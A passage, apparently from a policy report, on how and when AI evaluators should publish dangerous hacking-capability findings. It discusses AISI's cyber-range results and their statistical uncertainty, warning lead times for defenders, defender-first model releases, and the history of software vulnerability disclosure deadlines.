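Waiting allowed AISI to publish a proper technical report that compared three models, described how they had attacked the network and explained the router fault. Checking was especially worthwhile because the result surprised the people who ran the test. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that they had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer". When a model beats a test much sooner than its designers expected, the model may be better than they thought or the test may be easier, and here both seem to have been true.

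If AISI had announced on 14 November that GPT-6.2 Astra could break into a hardened company from outside, and had found the router fault a week later, it would have had to retract the claim, and people would have trusted its next warning less. It would not have had to retract the narrower claim that the model took control of a simulated network in 12 of 12 attempts, with safeguards off and nobody defending. That claim is still true, though the fault changes what the result means. AISI published the result and disclosed the fault rather than wait for a perfect test. It plans to run a later version of the range from two separate starting points, one outside the network and one with a foothold inside.

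The 14-day delay did only modest harm, because the public already had a warning. OpenAI's system card of 17 November rated both GPT-6.2 models Critical for hacking, and AISI's report added independent support. OpenAI didn't need the public report to act. According to Thesis9, it told The Guardian that it had launched the model with tighter safeguards after AISI tested the pre-release version. The order of events shows that a developer can tighten safeguards while the evaluator is still writing, though it doesn't prove that AISI's result caused the change.

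The 89-day delay for GPT-6 Astra is harder to defend. AISI estimates that downloadable models take 4 to 7 months to match a closed one, so the delay took up between two-fifths and three-quarters of that time. If AISI had a result in September or October, a one-page notice then would have given companies an independent reason to take OpenAI's rating seriously. If it ran the test only in November, the delay came mostly from building the range, and AISI could not have published earlier.

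### Figures that changed between reports

Some of AISI's earlier figures changed within weeks. The news site gentic.news reported that GPT-5.5 had completed The Last Ones, the 32-step range, in 2 of 10 attempts, against 3 of 10 for Mythos Preview. In a later post, AISI gave GPT-5.5 3 of 10 without explaining the difference. AISI may have rerun or rescored an attempt, or made ten new ones. If the two sets of ten were separate, pooling them would give the best estimate, 5 of 20, but if they were mostly the same attempts, pooling would count them twice. Readers can't tell which figure to use unless the evaluator says what changed.

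Mythos Preview's two scores on The Last Ones differ because the later one, 6 of 10, came from a newer checkpoint, though both were reported under the name "Mythos Preview". In AISI's tests, the newer checkpoint also completed Cooling Tower, AISI's other range at the time, in 3 of 10 attempts. Cooling Tower simulates an industrial control system, and no model had completed it before. The headline *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* omits the change of checkpoint, but the story explains it.

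AISI's trend estimate from its short tasks also changed. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and then Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 beat that trend by a wide margin. AISI had checked whether the February figure depended on any single model, and leaving out any one gave estimates between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The check was sensible, but it could not show how the next two models would perform. Those models also solved nearly all of the longest tasks, so the tests could no longer measure how much better they were.

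### What ten or twelve attempts can show

A model that succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts does not necessarily have a 30% chance of success. A fair coin tossed ten times will come up heads three times or fewer about one time in six. A confidence interval gives the range of true success rates that fit the result reasonably well. In the exact 95% version, often called the Clopper–Pearson interval, the lower limit is the success rate at which a result at least as high as the observed one would happen only 2.5% of the time. The upper limit is the rate at which a result as low or lower would happen only 2.5% of the time.

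For 3 of 10, those limits are about 7% and 65%. When every attempt succeeds, the upper limit is 100% and the lower one takes a single line of arithmetic. With 12 successes in 12 attempts, it is the rate *p* for which

*p*¹² = 0.025, so *p* ≈ 0.74.

| Test | Successes | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, The Last Ones, as first reported | 2 of 10 | 3% to 56% |
| GPT-5.5, The Last Ones, later figure | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
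| Mythos Preview, The Last Ones, first checkpoint | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Mythos Preview, The Last Ones, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| Mythos Preview, Cooling Tower, newer checkpoint | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | 72% to 100% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 74% to 100% |

The claim that a model *can* do something needs the least evidence. One genuine success is enough, so AISI could safely announce that the newer Mythos Preview had completed Cooling Tower, even though it failed in 7 of 10 attempts. A low success rate can still be dangerous. If the true rate were 7%, the bottom of the confidence interval, an attacker with ten independent tries would have a roughly even chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, though, because a failed attack may alert the defenders.

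Claims about how often a model succeeds need more care. Success in 6 of 10 attempts supports the claim that the model finishes the range fairly often, but not that it does so more than half the time, since the true rate could be 30%. Success in 12 of 12 supports the claim that GPT-6.2 Astra usually solves Zero Energy under the test conditions. "Always" would be too strong, because a model that fails one time in five would still succeed in all 12 attempts about 7% of the time.

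Comparisons between models are weaker still. The newer Mythos Preview checkpoint succeeded twice as often as the old one, but if the two were equally good and their nine successes fell at random among the 20 attempts, a gap of three or more would appear about 37% of the time. Cooling Tower, which no model had finished before, is better evidence of improvement. Likewise, the first reported results, 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5 and 3 of 10 for Mythos Preview, don't show that either model was better or that the two were equal.

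The two Astra models are indistinguishable on reliability, but GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was about 40% of its predecessor's, and its median run took little more than a third as long. Even when a model always beats a range, an evaluator can still learn something from its cost and speed.

Showing that a model *can't* do something takes the most evidence. If a model fails 12 times out of 12, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%. To get the upper limit below 5%, an evaluator would need 72 failures in a row, and even then the claim would cover only the tools and budget tested. A preliminary report can therefore warn of a danger on much less evidence than it needs to rule one out. OpenAI's announcement in August that it "cannot rule out" the Critical level for GPT-6 Astra needed no success rate, because it described what the company had failed to exclude.

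Extra runs can be cheap. At $168 each, 72 attempts by GPT-6.2 Astra would cost about $12,000 in model usage. Time is often a tighter limit than money. At least half of GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs took more than 15 hours, so AISI must have run several at once to fit them into four days. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours. At that pace, an evaluator with one copy of its range and less than a week of access could complete only two or three runs.

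These intervals describe the success rate on one range, set up in one way, and don't account for a faulty test. AISI ran GPT-6.2 Astra 12 times on one simulated company, which is very different from running it once on each of 12 companies. A thousand more successes on Zero Energy would push the lower limit close to 100%, but would provide no more evidence about whether the model could have got in with a correctly configured router.

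### The minimum a preliminary report must state

Most published AI test results leave out basic details needed to reproduce them. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 100,000 results and found at least one such detail missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model and measurement. It also found that 98.2% of the pairings of a model with a benchmark had results from only one party. When several organisations had reported the same measurement, their figures differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold about half the time. These are mostly ordinary benchmarks, but the disagreement is a reason to distrust any score that nobody else has checked.

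Reuel and colleagues propose a standard record for each evaluation, covering the test's design, the preparation, the runs, what happens to the test afterwards, and the reporting. They don't require evaluators to fill in every field, because a partial record in a common format is still useful. That suits a preliminary report, which has to be short and quick. For a dangerous-capability finding, though, an evaluator should still report the version tested, the timeline, the names of those who already have the result, and the runs it excluded.

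The report should specify which checkpoint was tested and whether customers will get the same one. The timeline should include the dates of testing and of any faults or version changes. Readers can use the list of recipients to see who has had time to act on the finding and whether the developer saw or approved the text.

Unreported runs can badly distort a success rate. A model with a true success rate of 30% has about a 5% chance of succeeding in at least 6 of 10 attempts. If the evaluator runs five sets of ten attempts and publishes only the best, the chance of reporting 6 or more successes rises to about 22%. The evaluator may honestly believe that the four weaker sets used poor instructions, but it should still disclose them. AISI handled this well with GPT-6 Astra by reporting that the twelfth run stopped because of an unrelated infrastructure fault. Readers who doubt that explanation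 can count the run as a failure, which lowers the bottom of the interval for the success rate from 72% to 62%.

A report should also give results both with and without safeguards, or say which are missing. The unsafeguarded result shows what could happen if the safeguards failed, and the safeguarded one shows what a company faces from people with ordinary accounts. OpenAI also offers approved security users an intermediate, more permissive version of GPT-6.2 Astra, which neither result would describe.

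A refusal rate is a poor substitute for a full test with safeguards on. In OpenAI's jailbreak tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%, so the share that got through fell from 41% to 8.5%. The share of attacks that a member of the public could complete may be higher or lower than 8.5%. An attacker can rephrase a refused request, which raises the odds of success, but a long attack may need the model to agree many times, which lowers them. Account monitoring may also end the attempt. Finding out how these effects combine requires running the whole attack against the public version.

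If an evaluator has only a few days before release, it makes sense to test the model without safeguards first. The developer may still be changing the filters, as OpenAI apparently was after AISI's November test, when a result with safeguards on would have been out of date by launch. The evaluator can test the public version afterwards as an ordinary customer. It may need to keep the details of a successful jailbreak private, but it can still report that it found one.

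For Heron, the invented model that an evaluator wrote about on 20 May, an adequate preliminary report could be this short:

> From 6 to 24 April, the evaluator tested the 1 March checkpoint of Heron with its safeguards off. Heron took over a simulated company network in 4 of 10 attempts, so the true success rate on this network is probably between 12% and 74%. The evaluator excluded an eleventh attempt because its server crashed. Each attempt had a limit of 50 million tokens, and nobody was defending the network. The evaluator has not tested Heron with safeguards on, or the version due for release on 1 June. The developer received the result on 27 April, and the national cyber agency received it on 29 April. The developer checked this text for confidential details but had no power to block it. The evaluator will publish a full report or a correction by 1 July.

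## How much time a warning gives defenders

A company that reads the Heron report on 20 May learns that an AI model can take over a small network, but not which flaws the model used, so it can't fix them. Its lead time is the number of days between the warning and the date attackers can use the capability. If that date is 1 June, the day of general release, the company has 12 days.

### Defending against an unnamed flaw

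The advice that Britain's NCSC issued on 1 December, alongside AISI's Zero Energy results, named no flaw either. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) lists the advice's three priorities. First, organisations should cut off internet access to any system that doesn't need it. They should put many of the remaining systems behind a private network or an identity check, monitor them continuously and install patches within hours. Second, they should retire old internet-facing systems that nobody can scan, patch or monitor, and until then assume that someone has already broken into them. Third, across the rest of the network, they should strengthen logins, test backups and rehearse their responses to an attack.

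These measures work because an attacker has to reach a system before exploiting it. If outsiders can't connect to an administrator's login page, a flaw in that page is much less dangerous, even if nobody knows about it. New Zealand's NCSC gives similar advice and suggests that organisations first list their systems that can be reached from the internet. Monitoring also helps against unknown flaws. Nobody was watching the Zero Energy network, and Britain's NCSC thinks defenders could probably detect attacks of that kind, though they would still have to respond in time.

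Faster patching helps only if a patch exists, but many victims of real attacks could have installed one. According to the NCSC's annual report, cited by Martin (2026) in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, even state-linked hackers often get in through flaws that the victim could already have patched. Some systems have no patches at all, as Paul Chichester of the NCSC noted in Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams*. He said the most useful thing an organisation can do is rehearse for an attack.

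Defensive measures take very different amounts of time. An administrator can take a login page off the internet in an afternoon, but replacing an old payroll system may have to wait for next year's budget. A warning can also give a security manager a reason to ask for money again, as when the NCSC said that a risk analysis from 2025 or earlier is probably out of date.

According to KBY Technologies, the NCSC says none of this advice is new. A warning therefore adds mostly urgency, and its value depends on whether people act on it.

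### Counting the exposed days

A simple calculation shows how much a few days might matter. Suppose organisations start protecting themselves on the day of the warning and finish at an even rate over 63 days, so that after *t* days the unprotected share is 1 − *t*/63. Attackers gain the capability on day *L*. Adding up the unprotected share from day *L* to day 63 gives

(63 − *L*)² / 126.

The result is measured in full-exposure days. If attackers have the capability, one full-exposure day is one day with every organisation unprotected, or two days with half of them unprotected.

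| Lead time | Full-exposure days left | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.5 | |
| 4 days | 27.6 | 12% |
| 12 days | 20.6 | 34% |
| 30 days | 8.6 | 73% |
| 63 days or more | 0 | 100% |

The first days of lead time are worth the most. With no prior lead time, an extra day of warning saves nearly one full-exposure day, because almost everyone would otherwise have been unprotected. The first week saves 6.6 full-exposure days, while the ninth week saves only 0.4. An evaluator who can publish a week before release instead of on release day should therefore treat that week as valuable, even though most organisations need much longer to finish preparing.

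The lead time also depends on the attacker. OpenAI first warned about GPT-6 Astra 27 days before it began opening access. If defenders had started work then, an attacker who could get past the safeguards on the first day would have had 10.3 full-exposure days, and one who had to wait months for a downloadable model to catch up would have had none. AISI's report came 89 days after the release. If defenders had ignored OpenAI's warning and started work only then, the first attacker would have had 89 full-exposure days before the work began and another 31.5 during it.

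These figures are optimistic, starting with the 63 days, which is the software industry's average time to fix a flaw. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) treats it as the time by which everyone has finished. If 63 days is the average and organisations finish at an even rate, the last one finishes on day 126. There would then be 63 full-exposure days without a warning, and 36.6 with a 30-day warning.

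Organisations also don't start work on the day of a warning. If a company needs two weeks to hold a meeting and assign staff, a 12-day lead time runs out before any work begins. The warning is still useful, because the company would otherwise have held the same meeting 12 days later.

Many organisations never act on a warning. Suppose 30% ignore it, and count exposure over the first 180 days after attackers gain the capability. With no lead time, total exposure is equivalent to every organisation being exposed for 76 days. A 30-day warning reduces this to 60 days and a 63-day warning to 54. Those 54 days come entirely from the organisations that ignored the warning, so an earlier warning would not reduce the total further.

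If the total is zero, every organisation has done what it can without knowing the flaw, but a model may still find a way through. The flaw remains until someone finds it and writes a patch.

### What access to the model adds

A limited release lets defenders look for flaws with the same model that attackers may later use. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview in April 2026 under the name Project Glasswing. About 50 partners, most of them responsible for widely used software, searched their own code. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 22 May the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws rated high or critical.

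The best-documented case is Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. According to Mozilla's account, quoted in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (Schneier, 2026), it fixed 22 security bugs in Firefox 148 while working with an earlier Anthropic model, Opus 4.6. An early version of Mythos Preview then led to fixes for 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150. Mozilla closed 423 vulnerabilities in April, compared with about two dozen in a typical month until recently, according to heise online's *As many Firefox vulnerabilities closed in April*. Schneier concluded that the technology favours defenders, provided they can write patches and get them to users quickly. Mozilla can do both because it employs the people who fix Firefox and sends updates straight to the browser.

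Volunteers who maintain open-source software have had a harder time. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, and by 22 May it had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to maintainers, 75 of which had been patched. It said many of the reports were recent and it was probably missing some patches, but it also said it was adding to an overloaded system. Some maintainers asked it to slow down. They had reason to be wary of machine-written reports. Mozilla wrote in *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* that only months earlier such reports were mostly known as "unwanted slop", easy to generate but slow to check.

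On the same date, Anthropic's dashboard showed 1,596 flaws of all severities disclosed and 97 patched (Openwall, 2026). In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier criticizes both the small number of patches and Anthropic's refusal to release details.

Over the summer, it became harder to explain the low number of fixes by saying it was still early. After nearly five months, Garrity (2026), of the security company VulnCheck, found 202 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger, against 26,153 claimed findings, in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. That is 0.8%, a harsh measure because maintainers hadn't yet heard about most of the findings. Of those the ledger listed as reported or fixed, about 9% were fixed. Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 patches, which Garrity couldn't reconcile with the ledger. Garrity also found that Claude had rated 91.5% of a set of flaws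 high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3%. On any of these counts, most of the delay now comes from checking and fixing flaws.

But defenders don't always need the newest model. In a trial described in the UK Government's *When AI Leaves the Lab*, teams from nine public bodies spent a month scanning government code with AI. The scans produced 407 findings for £13,000 in model usage, or about £32 each, excluding staff time, and the teams fixed all the critical weaknesses. Many models at or near the frontier scanned code about equally well when the process was well designed. Anthropic reports that its publicly available Opus 4.7 helped patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, mostly because companies were fixing their own code.

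A public warning can lead to fixes if a company responds by scanning its code with a model it can already buy. This only helps organisations that have their own code and people to repair it. A dental practice that runs another company's booking software has to wait for that company's update.

### The Oracle's Gambit

Landolt and colleagues tried to work out how long a defender-only release should last. Their July 2026 paper adapts earlier work on disclosure deadlines for software flaws and treats a model's release as a game between an AI lab, a defender and an attacker. The lab moves first by choosing when the defender and the attacker each get its new model. Those two then race over the same software flaws for up to 48 one-week rounds.

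The defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it. Users then install the patch at an even rate over nine weeks (63 days). The attacker only has to find the flaw and build an exploit, and can then use it every week against anyone who hasn't installed the patch. Once the patch is out, the attacker can also compare the old and new software to see what changed and build an exploit from that.

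Each step has some chance of succeeding in a given week, and better AI raises it. A step with a weekly chance of κ takes 1/κ weeks on average. Adding up these waits from the paper's estimates gives the average time each side needs for a single flaw:

| AI model used | Attacker has an exploit | Defender ships a patch |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39 weeks | 35 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 weeks | 13 weeks |
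| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 weeks | 10 weeks |

If both sides have Mythos Preview, the attacker is ready about three weeks before the patch ships. If the attacker has only Opus 4.6, the patch ships one to two weeks before the attacker is ready, though users still have to install it. Landolt and colleagues attribute the defender's disadvantage to its longer sequence of steps. But by these averages, the defender would have shipped first with GPT-4o, so the attacker's lead also comes from newer models being much better at writing exploits.

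The lab has three options. A public release gives the attacker and the defender the new model at once, and an embargo leaves both with the old one. Only a defender-first release creates a gap between them, because the defender gets the new model immediately and the attacker gets it after a set number of weeks.

The paper scores the defender's welfare as a negative number that combines damage from attacks with a small penalty for each action. With a public release of Mythos Preview, welfare is −13.22. Keeping the attacker on Opus 4.6 throughout raises it to −9.47 and cuts the frequency of attacks from 0.34 to 0.26. When both sides move from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, however, welfare barely changes and attacks become more frequent.

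A lab can't keep attackers a generation behind forever, and it loses money while it waits. Landolt and colleagues find that the best window is 12 weeks for one flaw and 24 weeks for two. The 24-week window gains 3.48 points of welfare over a public release, nearly all of the 3.75 available from a permanent gap, with an attack frequency of 0.27.

The direction of this result is more convincing than the number of weeks. The researchers estimated the weekly chances of success, rather than measuring them, by using a panel of five "experts", all of them the language model GPT-5.1 playing roles such as malware analyst and compliance officer. When they varied these chances within the panel's disagreement, a defender-first release was still best in 80% to 95% of trials for each pair of models. But five copies of one model may share the same mistakes, so their disagreement probably understates the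 uncertainty. The researchers also chose the weekly penalty for delay from a range in which a limited window is the best answer. A higher penalty would shorten the window, and a high enough one would remove it.

The game also has only one defender, who gets the model on the first day and can see the attacker's progress. In reality, only some software makers join the limited release. Defenders also may not get the full 24 weeks, because a downloadable model could catch up within 4 to 7 months. A rival's closed model could arrive even sooner, as GPT-5.5 did after Mythos Preview.

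The bigger limitation for an evaluator is that the game is about access to models and doesn't include public warnings. Publishing a finding doesn't give either side a better model, but it might shorten the nine weeks that users take to install a patch, which Landolt and colleagues hold fixed in their main results. They find that if everyone installed patches within a little over two weeks, attackers would gain almost nothing from studying them. Early access could help at an earlier stage, by getting patches written sooner.

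### What defenders did in 2026

On 7 April, the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell met the heads of large banks to make sure they knew of the risk, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell attributes the meeting to earlier talks between Anthropic and the government, which would mean that private notice prompted it.

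In Britain, officials relied on a published finding. On 15 April, the ministers Kendall and Jarvis (2026), in *AI cyber threats*, an open letter to businesses, cited AISI's evaluation and asked boards to discuss cyber risk at their next meeting, get certified under a basic government security scheme and sign up for the NCSC's free alerts. Six days later, Black (2026), in *Cyber Security implications of Frontier AI*, wrote to operators of essential services on behalf of Ofcom, the communications regulator. That letter also cited AISI, reminded the operators of their security duties and said that Ofcom would check on their progress. A regulator can't easily cite a confidential finding in a letter like this.

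The two letters described the same evaluation differently. The ministers called Mythos Preview "substantially more capable" at attacking than earlier models, while Black called it "incrementally more capable". A company could reasonably spend different amounts depending on which letter it read, so evaluators have good reason to write their own one-sentence summary for others to copy.

The NCSC then told organisations to prepare for an unprecedented volume of software updates, the security news site The Record reported. In June, the Five Eyes intelligence alliance warned that AI could transform hacking within months. Software makers issued patches at record rates after that warning, but by 22 September nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks (Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). There was still no such rise on 3 November, when Martin reported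 that the Linux kernel project had patched more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in a month. The head of the NCSC nevertheless expected that an unprecedented rise in incidents might come soon.

Attacks might have stayed level for reasons other than the warnings. Criminals may have been slow to change their methods, the safeguards on public models may have stopped many of them, or some victims may not have noticed the attacks yet.

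It's also unclear whether public findings caused the patching. Mozilla had been fixing bugs with AI since February, before the public had heard of Mythos Preview, so in the clearest case early access came before any public warning. One would also expect record numbers of new patches once software makers have better tools for finding flaws. A public warning should have more effect on how quickly customers install those patches, but the September report doesn't cover that. The annual report describes victims who hadn't installed patches, which suggests that many customers are still slow to do so.

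Publicity may also have played some part. Anthropic says Glasswing spurred many organisations outside the programme to scan their own code with public models, although it has an interest in saying so. Anthropic also added about 150 organisations to the programme in June (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026), and some of them may have applied because of the publicity. A better test would compare software makers inside and outside Glasswing, or check whether British companies installed patches faster after the April letters than similar companies elsewhere. Early access probably explains a good part of the increase in patches, but the effect of public findings on patch installation is unknown.

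Even defenders who take a warning seriously may be unable to act quickly. Dave Chismon of the NCSC, quoted in Martin's September report, points out that attacks are well suited to automation because an attacker can easily tell whether an exploit worked. Defenders work on live systems, where a bad patch can shut down the business, so a person has to approve each change, which makes it hard to patch within hours. The NCSC's annual report, however, argues that defenders keep an underlying advantage because they control their own networks, but only if they invest in using it.

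### A longer clock in biology

A few weeks of warning would achieve much less in biology. Scientists published the genome of the virus that causes COVID-19 on 11 January 2020, and Britain authorised its first vaccine on 2 December, almost 11 months later. That was exceptionally fast, and vaccinating people then took many more months. Vaccine developers also knew which virus they were fighting. They wouldn't know which pathogen to target if they had learned only that an AI model could help someone make a dangerous one.

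Governments could still use such a warning to stockpile masks, tighten the screening of DNA orders and look for unfamiliar pathogens in wastewater. Suppose this work took two years and protection grew steadily over that time. Without a warning, there would be 365 full-exposure days, and a 30-day warning would reduce them by only 8%, compared with 73% in the hacking example. A 73% reduction would require a warning almost a year before attackers could use the capability. Few evaluators get access to a model that early, so a useful warning would probably have to be based on the trend across earlier models. In the meantime, limits on who can use the model would have to provide most of the protection.

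## What software vulnerability disclosure shows about deadlines

Software security researchers had to decide when to publish their findings long before AI evaluators did. Someone who finds a flaw in a widely used program can tell everyone at once or tell only the vendor (the company or project that maintains the program). Immediate publication lets users protect themselves but also reveals the flaw to attackers. Telling only the vendor avoids informing attackers who haven't already found the flaw, but it gives the vendor little reason to fix it quickly. The usual compromise is a disclosure deadline, a date fixed in advance on which the finder publishes whether or not the vendor has acted.

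### From mailing lists to 45 days

In the 1990s, supporters of "full disclosure" posted flaws to public mailing lists such as Bugtraq, often with working attack code, because they thought vendors ignored private reports. Many vendors thought this was reckless. Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's security response centre, argued in *It's Time to End Information Anarchy* (2001) that researchers were handing blueprints to the people who wrote internet worms.

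By then the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a US government-funded body at Carnegie Mellon University that passes reports of flaws to vendors, had taken a middle position. In *New CERT/CC Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, Hernan (2000) announced on Bugtraq that from 9 October 2000 the centre would publish flaws 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch existed. It would still not publish exploits, according to Government Technology.

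CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* still sets a 45-day deadline. It allows earlier publication if attackers are already using the flaw, and later publication if the fix means changing a technical standard or the core of an operating system. CERT/CC thinks 45 days is already hard for a large organisation and that a shorter limit wouldn't help. It also defends publishing unpatched flaws, on the grounds that if no responsible body does so, people who find flaws often feel they have to publish them to force the vendor to act. A deadline therefore puts pressure on slow vendors and also discourages impatient researchers from publishing on their own.

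### Project Zero's 90 days

In 2014, Google created Project Zero, a team that looks for unknown flaws in Google's and other companies' software (Security Magazine). Its researchers had previously spent more than a decade letting vendors choose the disclosure date. Project Zero (2019; FAQ last updated July 2025) recalls that many fixes took over six months and some never came. The team settled on a 90-day deadline, and has since changed the details several times and scheduled two more changes.

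| From | When the technical details become public |
|---|---|
| 2014 | When the patch ships, or on day 90 |
| 2020 | On day 90, even if the patch ships earlier |
| 2021 | 30 days after the patch, or on day 90 if there is no patch |
| 13 November 2026 | On day 90 |
| 2 February 2027 | On day 60 |
| 3 January 2028 | On day 30 |

The 2021 rule's extra 30 days gave users time to install the patch, which The Record noted can take days or weeks in complex corporate networks. From February 2015 until November 2026, a vendor that had nearly finished a patch could also get a grace period of up to 14 days.

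In July 2025 Project Zero announced a trial in which it would publish a notice about a week after reporting a flaw to a vendor (Willis, 2025). The notice would name the vendor and the product and give the dates of the report and the deadline, but no technical details. It is mainly for companies that build other firms' components into their products. A chip maker may have a fix ready for weeks before phone makers put it into an update, and a phone maker that knows a report exists can ask about it. Willis expected some unwelcome attention for vendors with no such customers, but called the notice "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers". Project Zero's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* retains the notice.

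### Why the best deadline is neither zero nor never

Arora, Telang and Xu (2008), in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, treat the deadline as a game between a social planner and a vendor. The planner, which represents a body like CERT/CC, chooses how long to keep the flaw secret, and the vendor then chooses when to release the patch. A faster patch costs the vendor more but shortens the time users are exposed. The vendor bears only part of the users' losses, through lost sales and a damaged reputation, so it patches later than is best for society. The planner can make delay more expensive for the vendor by threatening to publish the flaw.

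A simplified version with invented numbers shows how the threat works. Suppose that shipping a patch on day *t* costs the vendor 8,100/*t*. Users lose 1 a day while the flaw is secret, because some attackers may find it anyway, and 16 a day once it is public but unpatched. The vendor feels a quarter of those losses. Without a deadline, it picks the day that minimises

8,100/*t* + *t*/4,

which is day 180. For society the whole loss counts, so the sum to minimise is 8,100/*t* + *t*, and the best day is 90. Once the flaw is public, the vendor's share of the daily loss jumps from 0.25 to 4. That makes it worth shipping as early as day 45, but no earlier. With any deadline between day 45 and day 180, the vendor ships on the deadline itself.

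| Deadline | Patch ships | Cost of patching | Users' losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | Day 45 | 180 | 720 | 900 |
| Day 30 | Day 45 | 180 | 270 | 450 |
| Day 45 | Day 45 | 180 | 45 | 225 |
| Day 90 | Day 90 | 90 | 90 | 180 |
| Never | Day 180 | 45 | 180 | 225 |

With these numbers, immediate publication is much worse than permanent secrecy. If the vendor bore a hundredth of the losses instead of a quarter, it would take 900 days to fix the flaw without a deadline, and secrecy would look worse. But the best date would still fall between the two, because a deadline helps only if it makes the vendor work faster, and beyond some point the vendor can't or won't.

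Arora and colleagues also consider users who can protect themselves without a patch, for example by switching off the affected feature. Workarounds give the planner more leverage, so the best deadline is shorter. They don't always lower the total cost, because users who have a workaround can make things worse for those who don't. The paper also finds that giving a vendor more time doesn't always produce a better patch.

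### Whether deadlines speed up patches

In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), Ashish Arora, Ramayya Krishnan, Rahul Telang and Yubao Yang used records of flaws from CERT/CC and the security site SecurityFocus to estimate how disclosure affects patching. Once a flaw was public, a vendor was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. For a vendor with a constant 1% chance of patching each day, that would cut the average wait from 100 days to about 40. Open-source projects patched faster than closed-source companies, and severe flaws got faster patches. A second public data set gave consistent results.

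However, disclosure was not random. If finders tend to publish when they know a patch is close, the estimated effect of disclosure is too high. If they mostly publish out of frustration with slow vendors, it is too low. Vendors also responded more slowly to flaws that CERT/CC had not published, perhaps because CERT/CC handled the more important flaws or because vendors respond better to a body they already deal with.

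Project Zero's own record is impressive, though it has no comparison group. By 29 July 2025, the team had made 2,131 reports under its 90-day rule and had published 95 of them without a patch. Vendors had therefore fixed 95.5% in time, counting fixes made during the two-week grace period. Of the 1,927 reports made since the grace period was introduced, vendors fixed 1,629 (84.5%) within 90 days and another 238 in the following two weeks. Project Zero also reports that one vendor's response time fell by 40% over seven years and that another doubled the frequency of its security updates.

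Vendors may have achieved some of that speed by delaying other fixes. Project Zero acknowledges that some vendors have prioritized its reports over those without a deadline. If a vendor has a fixed number of engineers, a deadline can lead it to fix a minor flaw before a serious one. Project Zero argues that more researchers should set deadlines, so that vendors have to go back to ranking flaws by their effect on users.

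The security engineer Eric Rescorla questioned whether finding and publishing flaws makes anyone safer at all. In *Paper announcement*, a post to Bugtraq, he reported that the data could not rule out that bugs in a given program are found at a constant rate over long periods. If the supply of flaws hardly shrinks, removing one leaves the software about as weak as before. Rescorla also thought attackers were unlikely to rediscover a flaw that a well-meaning researcher had found, so publishing it would create a danger for everyone slow to patch. The paper it announced, *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea*, adds that there was no good evidence that embarrassment makes vendors write more secure software.

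The 2010 study addresses only part of this, because it measures how fast vendors patch rather than how secure their products become. Rescorla's result was also limited, since he failed to rule out a constant rate but didn't establish one. The argument about rediscovery has held up worst. By 2019 Project Zero thought attackers found the same flaws often enough that its policy had to allow for it, and AI has since greatly reduced the resources needed to search. *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* presents a game in which disclosure can be the best policy only when attackers need few resources to search for unknown flaws, since secrecy protects few people if attackers would find the flaw anyway.

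### How the Spectre and Meltdown embargo broke

Spectre and Meltdown were design flaws in processors that let a program read memory it shouldn't have had access to. Google's Project Zero reported them to Intel, AMD and Arm on 1 June 2017. Protecting users meant changing operating systems, browsers and cloud services as well as the chips' own software, so Google extended its deadline. The companies agreed on an embargo, in which everyone who knew about the flaws promised to publish nothing before 9 January 2018.

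Linux developers work in public, though. In late 2017 they rushed through a large change to the way Linux separates its own memory from that of ordinary programs. On 26 December an AMD engineer submitted a note that explained why AMD's chips didn't need the change and described the kind of attack involved. The technology site The Register worked out the story and published it on 2 January. Google published the details the next day, six days earlier than planned and, by Project Zero's count, 216 days after the first report.

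The preparations revealed the flaws without anyone leaking a confidential document. Any embargo that lets defenders act has this problem, because the more they do, the more outsiders can see. Two other research teams had discovered Meltdown independently, so keeping it from attackers never depended on the embargo alone.

The risk of a leak also grows with the number of organisations that know the secret. Suppose each has a 1 in 200 chance of revealing it during the embargo. With 50 organisations, the chance that at least one does so is 22%, and with 500 it is 92%. Project Zero normally refuses to share its reports with affected third parties and asks vendors not to share them unnecessarily. It has seen embargoes lead to leaks, slower patches and inconsistent decisions about who gets included. Decisions about whom to include were also inconsistent for Spectre and Meltdown. Large cloud companies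 knew for months, but Intel had not told the US government's computer emergency team before the news broke.

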